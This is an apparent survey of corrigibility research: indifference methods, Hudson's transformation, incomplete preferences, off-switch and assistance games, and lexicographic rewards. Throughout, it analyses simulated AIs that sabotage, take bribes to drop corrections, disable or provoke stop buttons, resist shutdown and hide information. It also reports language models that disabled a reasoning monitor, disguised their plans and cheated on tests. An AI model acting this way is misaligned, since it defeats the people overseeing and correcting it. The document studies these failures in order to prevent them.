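Holtman proves that before the order, the AI takes exactly the actions that an AI with the old reward would take, and that after the order, it takes exactly those of an AI with the new reward. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The AI always has a best action available that leaves its reward function intact, so nothing in its surroundings can force or bribe it to change.
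- The value of a reward doesn't depend on which reward function the AI is running.
- The physical world doesn't react to which reward function the AI is running.

In one simulation, a visitor offers the AI extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The AI accepts six cars and then goes back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, the bribe must exceed 5,000 cars, but the penalty also lets anyone who can threaten such a change extort smaller amounts.

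A failure of the third assumption matters more here because it gives the AI a reason to cause orders again. The AI can raise its correction by lowering V(new reward), so it builds a device that detects when its hardware holds the new reward function and then sabotages the production of electric cars. The device is meant to go off only inside the calculation of that value. In every run with this option, the simulated AI built the device and lobbied for an earlier order to collect the correction. An improved layer computes both values as if the hardware held the same reward function, so the device never goes off and the last two assumptions become unnecessary.

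The proof does not by itself rule out the AI pressing or disabling the button. To prevent this, Holtman relies on the layer that makes the AI indifferent and on the action having some drawback. If pressing the button lowered car production in that step by 1%, the AI left it alone. If pressing made no difference to production, the AI was willing to do it or not, and if it raised production by 1%, the AI either pressed the button or disabled it. An exactly indifferent AI will therefore act on the button for even a small side benefit.

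Holtman proposes building hardware that makes interference difficult. An operations centre could, for example, send the AI regular permission messages signed with a secret key, and the AI would treat their absence as an order to stop. To fake permission, the AI would have to crack the encryption or raid the centre. This does more to prevent the AI from disabling the stop button than from triggering it, because the AI might cause a stop order just by blocking its own receiver.

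#### Paying for the upkeep of obedience

With the balancing layer alone, the AI still neglects what it will need after an order. In one run, it could give up one car to stop a process that would later wreck its ability to build electric cars. It kept the car, and after the order its production eventually fell to zero. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which the AI could no longer earn a set minimum under the new reward. With that penalty, the AI gives up the car. Because the penalty doesn't depend on when the order comes, it gives the AI no reason to lobby. When two options for a second assembly line cost the same and the AI can stop only one of them, the penalty also makes it choose that one.

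This answers Theorem 6 only for harms that the new reward measures. The reward would not penalize a second line that made only petrol engines, because it counts finished cars. Even without a penalty, Holtman expects advanced AIs to prefer subordinates they can redirect, since their own plans may change. This is a plausible prediction about most situations, but it is not part of the proof.

Indifference also still causes some waste. In the sixth step, just before the order, the AI stops production to install equipment for building petrol cars faster, even though it knows that the order is about to come and that it will never use the equipment.

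### Hudson's transformation

Where the earlier designs ask what the AI would have earned without an order, Hudson asks what it would earn if it turned the order down. The method, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, concerns updates. An update is any change to the AI's goal, with shutdown as one case, and a request for one through an approved channel is an order. The transformation has four steps:

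1. Whenever the AI chooses an action, it also chooses whether to accept or reject any update that people request during that action. Rejecting is free.
2. For each action, the AI predicts the total reward that its original goal would yield if it took the action and rejected updates.
3. As soon as it chooses an action, it receives that prediction as its reward, whether it chose to accept or to reject. Its discount factor is 0, so it attaches no value to later rewards.
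4. It receives a small bonus, δ, if it chose to accept.

Q(s, a₀) is the predicted total when the AI is in situation s and chooses a₀, which means "take action a and reject updates". Action a earns Q(s, a₀) if the AI rejects updates and Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts them.

An AI that could reject orders without penalty would have no reason to disable the button, because the detour would only delay its task. The reward for every action is set as if the AI will reject the order, so the detour stays unattractive. The bonus then leads the AI to accept the order.

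With a bonus δ of 1, the delivery robot earns 10 + 1 = 11 if it just delivers and accepts updates, and 10 if it just delivers and rejects them. (Here δ is an amount of reward, not the added chance of an order as in the earlier formulas.) It earns 10.5 if it solicits orders and accepts them, 8 if it provokes them and 10.9 if it fabricates them. The robot gets the bonus in all three cases, but it would also get it by just delivering and accepting updates.

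Unlike an obedience premium, the bonus depends on the robot choosing to accept whatever request might arrive, and the robot keeps the bonus even if none does. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, an informal account of the method, explains that this gives the AI no incentive to have a request sent.

The discount factor of 0 matters for the same reason. With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI would value later rewards, and a bonus of 1 in every step would be worth 10 over an endless run. An update that replaced its goal would end those bonuses. The AI would have a reason to accept updates, but also a reason to make sure that nobody requested any. With a discount factor of 0, only the present bonus counts. The AI can still carry out long plans, because each prediction already takes the distant future into account.

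The method also avoids the coin trick. If the AI builds the arm, the coin lands tails, and the AI then rejects the resulting order, the task is still worth nothing. The AI predicts 5 with or without the arm, and less with it if building the arm reduces the reward.

Hudson proves that an AI with the new goal never chooses an action because it would prevent an update, and that until the first request, the AI performs as well on its original goal as before. If updates leave the goal in place, no other goal with the first property gives better performance on the original task. The results apply to goals under which it doesn't matter in itself which goal the AI has. The performance result also assumes that the world responds to the AI's actions and not to which goal it has, which is similar to Holtman's third assumption.

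The main caveat, given in a footnote, is that the transformed goal discourages blocking updates only when doing so hinders the AI's task. Hudson concludes that designers must ensure that any disruption of the update channel hinders the task at least slightly. Likewise, the goal discourages causing requests only when that hinders the task. If two delivery routes are equally fast and one runs past an operator who stops every robot he sees, the robot has no reason to avoid that route. And if a tunnel without reception is a second quicker, the robot takes it only to save time, even though no orders will reach it there.

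The bonus doesn't reward the AI for maintaining the update channel either. An AI can collect δ for choosing to accept updates even if the channel broke a week ago. Hudson deals with part of this problem in an extended version that penalises the AI for creating other agents that resist updates. That version assumes designers already know which actions create such agents, and they may not.

### Three tests of the transformation

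Hudson trained small neural networks in two gridworlds. In one, an agent received a reward of 32 for reaching a goal and had to cross two tiles on the way, each with a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown signal. Only one tile used the approved channel, and the agent could disable either tile by pushing a button. The agent was supposed to disable the unapproved tile and accept a shutdown from the approved one. Hudson trained each of five designs 64 times. The table shows how the designs behaved when both tiles were active.

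| Design | Accepted the approved shutdown | Pushed the button that disables it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.25% | 10.94% |
| Reward of 2 for accepting | 6.25% | 10.94% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting | 9.38% | 10.94% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 62.5% |
| Transformation, with a bonus of 8 | 89.06% | 3.12% |

Since the signal came only 90% of the time, 89.06% is close to the maximum. The agents that couldn't refuse a shutdown mostly learned to prevent the request, as the theory predicts. When only the unapproved tile was active, all the transformed agents reached the goal.

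The reward of 128 for accepting shutdown is an obedience premium, four times the value of the task. The best policy under this reward is to loop back over the tile to trigger a signal, but none of the trained agents did this. Most refused the signal and went on to the goal, so they hadn't learned to take the larger reward when it was offered. Hudson had pretrained all the agents on runs in which they rejected every shutdown, which may have made the habit hard to break.

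The other gridworld came closer to producing it. Agents earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision had a 90% chance of triggering an update, after which the agent would pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents had an acceptance rate of 97.67%, compared with 96.41% for agents given a large reward for being updated and 5.13% for agents with ordinary training. Where fruit was scarce, the rates were 94.96%, 74.41% and 5.14%, respectively. Agents that couldn't refuse an update avoided supervision. In the richest environment, they picked an average of 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit, while ordinary agents picked 7.82.

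The agents with a large reward behaved much like the transformed ones, except that when they were next to a ripe fruit, they often ignored it and headed for a supervised one to get updated. This is a small-scale example of soliciting, in which an agent neglects its task to bring on an order that brings more reward. Hudson does not claim to have shown agents seeking updates as soon as possible, and where fruit was plentiful, both groups got their update after about 2.2 steps. Where it was scarce, the agents with a large reward took 2.4 steps and the transformed agents took 3.1.

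In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73.4% of the time on average. When they were also told to pursue the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The method is designed only to make a bad goal correctable, so as expected, the models still cheated on about 92% of the tasks.

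This last test provides little evidence about incentives. The models had instructions to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it, so the test mostly shows that they can follow those instructions. It also measured only whether the models prevented a shutdown, not whether they sought one.

Some doubts about the method concern training. A commenter on *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* objected that to predict what happens when an AI rejects updates, designers must let it reject them for many steps, which seems safe only in a simulation. The reply was that a pretrained model that already understands the world would need far fewer steps, and that all training outside a simulation carries this risk. The commenter also doubted that trained systems pursue their reward. The reply was that this might be so, but the transformed reward would still reinforce accepting updates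 at every step. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the guarantee, because the proofs describe an AI that pursues the transformed goal.

### No preference between short runs and long ones

If an agent is indifferent between two outcomes, a small advantage to either one is enough to make the agent prefer it. Thornley proposes to avoid this by dropping the Second Theorem's assumption that an agent either prefers one of two prospects or rates them equal. He would train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would neither prefer one of the two nor rate them equal when an order cuts one run short and the other continues.

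Having no preference between two things differs from rating them equally. Suppose an AI that discovers facts is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with five. If the short run gains a fourth fact, the AI will prefer it. Thornley's agent has no preference either before or after the extra fact. Its designer doesn't have to find the exact payoff that makes the two runs equally good, because the agent never weighs them against each other.

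Such an agent chooses between acts by comparing what each would achieve in a short run and, separately, in a long one. Suppose a robot gets 4 for just delivering if an order stops it early and 10 if none does, while ramming shelves gets it 3 and 7. Delivering is better at both lengths, so the robot delivers. Ramming makes an early stop far more likely, but that doesn't affect either comparison. If the designer added an obedience premium of 100 points to every run that ends with an order, the robot would compare 104 with 103 for the short run and still deliver.

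Thornley and his collaborators have tried to train this pattern into small gridworld agents that collect coins and can press a button to lengthen their run. An agent's reward depends on how many of the coins available at its chosen run length it collects, and shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. Agents trained this way learned to vary their run length while still collecting coins efficiently, whereas agents with an ordinary reward settled on one length. This shows that a reward can produce the intended choices in a simple setting, but not that the agents lack the preference in Thornley's sense, since they might also vary their choices because doing so earns more reward.

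Hudson criticizes the proposal because it can reduce performance and because it makes the agent treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose a command works 999 times in 1,000. When the agent considers long runs, it considers only the one case in which the command fails, and it plans as if that case were sure to happen. It might spend its last moments gathering supplies for tomorrow when it should be shutting down safely.

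The structure of the proposal provides part of an answer. Thornley's agent may prepare for its unlikely survival, but it has no reason to make survival likelier, because it doesn't consider that probability when comparing its options. Other agents waste preparation too. Holtman's AI installs equipment just before the order that makes it useless, and Hudson's AI values each action as if it were going to reject the update. Hudson's design adds a separate decision to accept, with its own reward, so that planning for a future that won't come doesn't interfere with obeying.

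Thornley's proposal also covers only orders that change how long the AI runs. A command to stop does this, but "use the other door" or "make the report shorter" may not. If the AI earns a premium for following instructions like these, it will prefer a run with more of them to an equally long run with fewer.

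## Obeying because orders carry information

Indifference designs calculate what the AI would gain or lose from an order and cancel it out. An assistance game doesn't reward the AI for obeying. The AI is unsure of the human utility it is trying to maximise, and it obeys because orders carry information about that utility. Many papers call this model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Without an obedience premium, the AI can't gain from an order as such, but it might still seek orders for the information in them.

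### Why waiting is never worse

The simplest assistance game is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person's decision. Being off is still worth 0, but U is now the plan's value to the person. The robot knows that the person, unlike a power cut, will stop the plan if U is negative and allow it otherwise.

Waiting therefore yields U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad. Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as much as the robot gets by acting, which is U, and at least as much as it gets by switching itself off, which is 0. The same must hold on average:

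E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting rather than acting at once is the chance that the plan is harmful times the average harm if it is. The gain from waiting rather than switching off is the chance that the plan is good times the average benefit if it is. If the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way, both gains are positive, so waiting is strictly best.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings she prevents, which have a probability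 of 0.4 and an average loss of 20.

Rob benefits only from a genuine answer from Alice, so it has no reason to get an order except by asking her. If it does something harmful to provoke her into stopping it, the harm lowers its own payoff, which is her utility. Forging a veto would teach it nothing about what she wants.

All this assumes the AI is already trying to maximise a human's utility. Hudson calls building such an AI a difficult open problem, and considers it an advantage that the corrigibility transformation works with any goal.

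### When a question is worth asking

The original game has no penalty for asking. If a question takes some of Alice's time or attention, Rob should ask only when the expected value of her answer exceeds the loss from interrupting her. In the hotel example the answer is worth 8, so Rob should ask if that loss is less than 8.

Suppose Rob then learns more about Alice's taste, and thinks the next hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her. Booking it without asking is worth 40. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so her answer adds only 0.5. If interrupting her subtracts 1, Rob now books without asking. Once Rob is sure that a hotel is worth between 20 and 60, no truthful answer could change its decision, so asking would only waste her time.

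An assistance-game AI asks for orders, but it stops as it learns. An AI with an obedience premium has no such stopping point, because it gets as much reward for obeying the hundredth order as the first. The assistance-game AI may still ask a lot at the start of a long job. If Rob will book fifty hotels for Alice, one answer about her taste can improve all fifty bookings, so it may be worth far more than its benefit to the first booking alone.

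Recent designs penalize interruptions in different ways. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) compares its uncertainty about a person's goal with a penalty that is high just after it has asked something and then falls steadily to a minimum. It asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, such as whether a dish should be warm or chilled, which separates oatmeal from a parfait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) penalizes an agent once for submitting a question and again for the time a person spends answering, so even a withdrawn question carries a penalty. It also penalizes delay, which gives the agent a reason to put urgent questions first. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the user may be able to correct the assistant after it acts. Mistakes that are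 easy to correct matter less, which should leave the assistant with less reason to ask beforehand.

Language models may not show this restraint unless they learn it. *PACT* (2026) compared ways of getting an assistant to ask for clarification over a series of tasks. Assistants that relied on prompting either asked too often or acted while still unsure. Those that had learned a policy for when to ask and when to act tended to ask when uncertain and, later in the series, to rely on what they already knew. *AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that rewarding a model for single responses that people rate highly, as in ordinary training, discourages it from asking questions. It trained an assistant that didn't know the goal in advance to help a person build structures in Minecraft, and found that assistance games this complex are tractable.

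The penalty for interrupting the person matters as much as the AI's uncertainty. If a designer sets the penalty too low, the AI will ask too many questions even without an extra reward for obeying. In a full assistance game, the person's dislike of interruptions is part of their utility, so the AI also has to learn how strong that dislike is.

### Adding a bonus for accepting a veto

A designer who doesn't trust an AI to obey just because orders carry information might add a bonus, b, whenever it accepts a veto. An example invented for this report shows what could go wrong. An AI can propose one of two plans, and it knows the person well enough to predict the reply to either.

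| Proposal | Value to the person if carried out | Reply | AI's payoff without the bonus | AI's payoff with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | Approval | 1 | 1 |
| Plan B | −10 | Veto | 0 | b |

Without the bonus, the AI proposes plan A. Once the bonus b is greater than 1, it does better by proposing plan B to get it vetoed. If plan A were worth only 0.2, a bonus of 0.3 would be enough to make the AI switch to plan B.

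The person loses the benefit of plan A, and may lose more. Suppose b is 2 and the person overlooks the harm in one proposal out of twenty. Proposing plan B is then worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 to the AI, more than the 1 it would get from plan A. The AI therefore proposes plan B, and one time in twenty the person suffers a harm that the AI foresaw.

An assistance-game AI normally asks less as it gets to know the person, but with a large enough bonus for obeying, the same knowledge makes it better at finding plans the person is sure to veto. Its proposals also become less useful to the person, because proposing a plan may now be evidence that the AI thinks the plan is bad.

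Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a similar case. An AI that is learning a person's values receives a reward of 100 for shutting down, although the person gains nothing from a shutdown and could gain at most 2 from the AI's work. The reward makes a faulty AI shut down, but it also makes a correctly programmed one go to the state where it can shut down and then do so, which leaves the person with nothing.

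### When people give the wrong orders

So far we have assumed that the person always makes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

To model less extreme cases, they assume that the person approves a plan with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 10, the person approves a plan worth 40 about 98% of the time and a plan worth 5 only about 62% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

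σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how fast the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions track the plan's value, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. Waiting becomes more attractive as the robot gets less sure, and less attractive as the person gets more erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

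In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth shows that even a small error rate can make asking worse than acting. In the second hotel example, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Suppose Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants with probability ε, whether because she is lying or deceiving herself or because Rob mishears her. Deferring to her answer is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. In the first example, where Rob was much less sure, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, and Rob should defer unless more than about 31% of answers are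 misleading.

Neth also separates learning from deferring. Rob never loses by hearing a free answer and then making up its own mind. Deferring means doing what Alice says, even if Rob would otherwise overrule her. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the second hotel whatever she answered, so her veto would have no effect. Rob's willingness to listen at all depends on how it makes decisions, because an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information for fear of being misled.

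One reply is that Rob is right to overrule Alice when she has probably made a mistake. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and writing down the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. In Neth's higher-stakes example, a climate plan would permanently turn the sky orange, and an AI that is confident in the plan and slightly doubts people's answers may go ahead without asking.

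### When inferring does better than obeying

Whether a robot should overrule people depends on how well it can learn from them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this over many rounds, in each of which a person orders one of several actions and the robot decides whether to comply. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, which for a delivery route might be speed, noise and cost. Only the person knows the weights, but the person sometimes orders the wrong action. A blindly obedient robot always follows the order. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

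If its model of the person is correct, the best inferring robot is expected to do at least as well as the obedient one in every round, because it can always follow the order and departs from it only when its beliefs favour another action. Milli and colleagues also prove that this robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose a person sends the delivery robot by the quiet route nineteen mornings in a row and then, half asleep, picks the noisy one. The obedient robot takes the noisy route, but the inferring robot may treat the order as a slip.

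In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the inferring robot earned more than the obedient one, and its advantage grew towards the maximum possible. But it also obeyed less and less often, until it followed only the orders that were best. When the person giving orders was more erratic, the robot gained more in the end but took longer to do so, because each order carried less information.

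These results depend on the robot's model of what people care about. If the model leaves out some features, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a robot that doesn't know its owner cares about noise will see the choice of a slow, quiet route as a mistake and correct it. Irrelevant extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so it obeys more often, and it still outperforms the blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to risk including too many features rather than too few.

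How the robot estimates the weights also matters. The theoretically best robot combines the orders with its initial beliefs about the weights. A simpler robot picks whichever weights make the orders so far most likely. Unlike the theoretically best robot, it is guaranteed to follow a person's first order whenever any inferring robot would, and to choose the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is.

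Milli and colleagues turn the first of these properties into a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often an estimate based on a single order would have led it to follow that order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them otherwise.

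In this model, the robot receives an order every round whatever it does, so it cannot solicit one. The theorem shows that rewarding literal obedience can leave the person worse off even when the AI has no influence over its orders.

### An AI that learns the wrong values

The proofs assume that the AI's model of human values contains the truth. Carey examines what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. In Carey's basic game, an AI can take a safe option worth 1 to the person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. One AI in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

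The faulty AI prefers the risky option in both cases, so nothing the person tells it about the two possibilities can change its choice. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the AI expects at least 2 points from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. It ignores the order, and in 5% of games the person loses 50 points. The average loss of 2.5 points is more than the person can gain from the rest of the game.

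If the designer hard-codes the AI to shut down on command, the person can order the safe option first, then order a shutdown if the AI disobeys. The person then gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can take a detour around the state where the shutdown button works, it will. Giving the AI a payoff for shutdown equal to what it expects from carrying on doesn't reliably prevent this. The AI passes through that state if the detour would lower its payoff by 0.01, but still takes the detour if that would raise its payoff by 0.01.

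The test proposed by Milli and colleagues can fail in the same way. Carey imagines an AI that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, the AI never shuts down.

Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for the cases where everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the designers having got the AI's values and beliefs right. This is a response to the fair objection that almost any design fails if somebody programs it wrongly, and that no one claimed the theorems would hold with false beliefs. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and whose code people can verify. This would deal with an AI that ignores orders, but the AI would also need a reason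 to leave the module alone, which brings back the problem of setting its payoffs before an order comes.

### An AI with nothing left to learn

Even a correctly programmed AI has a reason to defer only while it has something to learn. Suppose it is unsure which of three utility functions describes what people want. If they tell it to stop, that is evidence that it has been pursuing the wrong one, which gives it a reason to stop. But it might do even better by continuing to observe people until it works out which function is right, then pursuing that one. An AI that foresees this may resist shutdown so it can finish learning. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from an order, and any chance of a mistaken veto makes deferring worse than acting on its own judgment. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

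Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources may disable its off switch, consult them and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an AI's deference depends on both what other information is available to it and how well its confidence matches the facts.

A person's own behaviour can also remove the AI's uncertainty. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helps a person build one of two block shapes and updates its beliefs after each of the person's moves. How much a move reveals depends on the person's whole strategy. A person who deliberately makes informative moves gets better help sooner, but also leaves the robot sooner with no reason to wait for instructions. Designers can't avoid this by making people's preferences impossible to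 learn from their behaviour, because orders would then carry no information either.

Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI that has correctly learned what people want will stop whenever stopping is best, so it doesn't need to defer. The danger comes from an AI that has become certain of something false because it never considered the truth as a possibility. If Rob is convinced that Alice loves luxury, it may take her request for a cheap room as politeness. On this view, the objection is a version of Carey's.

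The reply is right about the fault, but it doesn't remove the need for an off switch. People want one largely because they can't be sure they have given the AI the right possibilities to consider. A more modest defence is that AIs will be uncertain for a long time and easier to correct while they are. That may be true, but the protection would weaken as AIs got better at learning about people.

Longer jobs also give a robot a reason to ignore a shutdown order. In a single round, it has nothing else to offer once the person rejects its plan, but with a hundred rounds left, it may have better plans to propose. Letting the person also reply "not that, but wait" helps, because the robot can then infer from "shut down" that its other plans aren't wanted either.

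### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI has obtained code to do this. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

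| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should approve, which gives an average payoff of 1. Even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the AI's goals, the pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, because legacy code does little harm on the wrong system, while modern code crashes it and the person can prevent the crash.

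Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows. But when the person knows only part of what the AI knows, giving them more information can make the AI defer less. They show this with an example that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code.

| Operating system | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
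| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait, for an average payoff of 1. If the person sees the whole number, the AI should run type A code at once and wait only with type B. Because the AI no longer waits every time, the person can infer from a wait that the code is type B, then refuse it on version 1.0 and approve it on the other two versions. This raises the average payoff to 4/3, compared with at most 7/6 if the AI still always waited.

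Letting the AI send messages doesn't necessarily make it defer more either. If it can tell the person everything it knows, it can always defer. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one message to the set can turn an AI that always defers into one that hardly ever does.

In these examples the AI bypasses the person because that serves the person better. Garber and colleagues argue that this may still be a problem, because the shared payoff may not capture everything the person cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their model, on which Nayebi later built, assumes a single round, a rational person and no penalty for asking questions.

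Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that an AI that shares a person's goals may still have a reason to hide things from them. They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows how the AI behaves can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. *AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the AI's reward depends on what the person wants and not on the feedback it gets.

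They find three reasons an AI might hide information. One is to signal something only it knows. In their experiments, this incentive was stronger when the AI had more private information, even though hiding things destroyed information the person could have used. Another is to keep details from a person who makes more mistakes when given the full picture.

The remaining reason comes closest to soliciting an order by improper means. Suppose Rob wants to find out whether Alice cares more about quiet or price, and she is choosing between a quiet hotel and a cheap one. If she sees a notice about building work next to the quiet hotel, she will take the cheap one whatever her priorities, so Rob will learn nothing. If Rob hides the notice, her choice reveals her priorities. She may have a bad night, but Rob can plan her later trips better. Emmons and colleagues prove that this kind of incentive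 to hide information can arise when people choose only for the immediate result. It disappears if they can tell the AI what they prefer.

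## Putting deference first and guarding it with other rewards

In some of the games that Garber and colleagues describe, an AI that shares a person's goals still does better by not asking. Nayebi prevents this with a reward for waiting that outweighs anything at stake in the task. The AI waits even when it is certain what the person wants, so the design doesn't require uncertainty about human preferences, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes.

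Unlike the obedience premium that Soares and colleagues warned about, this reward doesn't depend on the person's answer.

### Five rewards in order of rank

Rewards ranked in strict order of priority are called lexicographic, after dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. An AI with such rewards compares its options on the top reward and uses the next one only to break ties. The "non-Archimedean" utilities in the title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* work this way, so no amount of a lower-ranked good adds up to any amount of a higher one.

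Nayebi's five rewards, from the top, are:

1. Deference. The AI gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting for a decision, −1 for acting without one and −1 for switching itself off.
2. Switch access. The AI gets 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as it would have been had the AI done nothing, and as little as −1 if its move changes that chance.
3. Truthfulness. The AI gets +1 if everything it tells the person is true, and −1 if anything is false.
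4. Low impact. The AI gets 0 if it leaves a chosen set of measures where they would have been without it, and as little as −1 if it shifts them. One measure might be whether the AI's own values are unchanged.
5. The task. The AI gets its ordinary task payoff, which always lies between −B and B.

The AI multiplies each reward by a weight and adds up the results. A sum like this can imitate a ranking as long as the task payoff has a cap and the higher weights are large enough. Call the weights α₁ to α₅, in descending order, and let m be the smallest impact penalty above zero that the AI can incur. Nayebi requires three gaps:

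- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅ / m

Suppose the delivery robot's task payoff runs from −10 to 10 and m is 0.5. Weights of 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1 then satisfy all three conditions, since 100 is more than 60 + 25 + 10, 60 is more than 25 + 10, and 50 is more than 20 / 0.5. If the robot honestly proposes a delivery worth 10, waits, and gets approval, it scores 100 + 60 + 10 = 170. If the person tells it to stop, and being off is worth 0, it scores 160. If it delivers without asking, it scores at most −100 + 60 + 10 = −30.

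### Why the AI always waits

Theorem 1 covers a single round. Nayebi proves it by taking any policy that sometimes breaks a rule, replacing each violation with the safer choice, and showing that the score goes up. The comparison pits the worst that can happen after the safer choice against the best that can happen after the violation. With the robot's weights, it looks like this:

| Safer choice and violation | Worst score for the safer choice | Best score for the violation | Margin |
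|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, rather than acting or switching off | −20 | −30 | 10 |
| Waiting and telling the truth, rather than lying | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Waiting, truthful and without impact, rather than with some impact | 150 | 145 | 5 |

A robot that waits scores higher than one that acts unasked, even if the first lies, has the greatest possible impact and botches its task while the second gets everything else right. The switch needs no separate comparison, because a robot that waits leaves it alone. Once the robot has met these conditions, it chooses whatever is best for the task. This meets every requirement Soares and colleagues set except the one about successors, which needs more than one round.

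The proof doesn't depend on how sensible the person is or on what the person and the AI each know. In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, the AI did best by running legacy code without asking, for an average payoff of 1.75. Nayebi's AI would wait for the person's decision instead. If it could tell the person which version the code was for, the person could refuse both harmful combinations, and the average would rise to 2. If it couldn't, it would still wait, and the average would fall to 1.

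A trained AI will have these rewards only approximately. Theorem 2 says that the chance of a violation is at most

(1/10 + 1/50 + 1/5) × (planning error + 4 × reward error),

where the denominators are the margins in the table. If the AI plans perfectly but its learned score is off by up to 0.1, the limit is 0.32 × 0.4, or about 13%. To get it below 1%, the learned score must be accurate to within about 0.008, on a scale where ordinary good behaviour scores 170. Making all the weights ten times larger would widen the margins tenfold, but it would also multiply any error in the individual rewards by ten.

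### Vetoes, forged approvals and selective truth

The robot gets +100 whether the person approves or refuses its plan, so it has no reason to propose a bad plan just to have it vetoed, as the AI with a veto bonus did. It also can't gain by ramming shelves to get itself stopped, because acting without asking first turns the +100 into −100.

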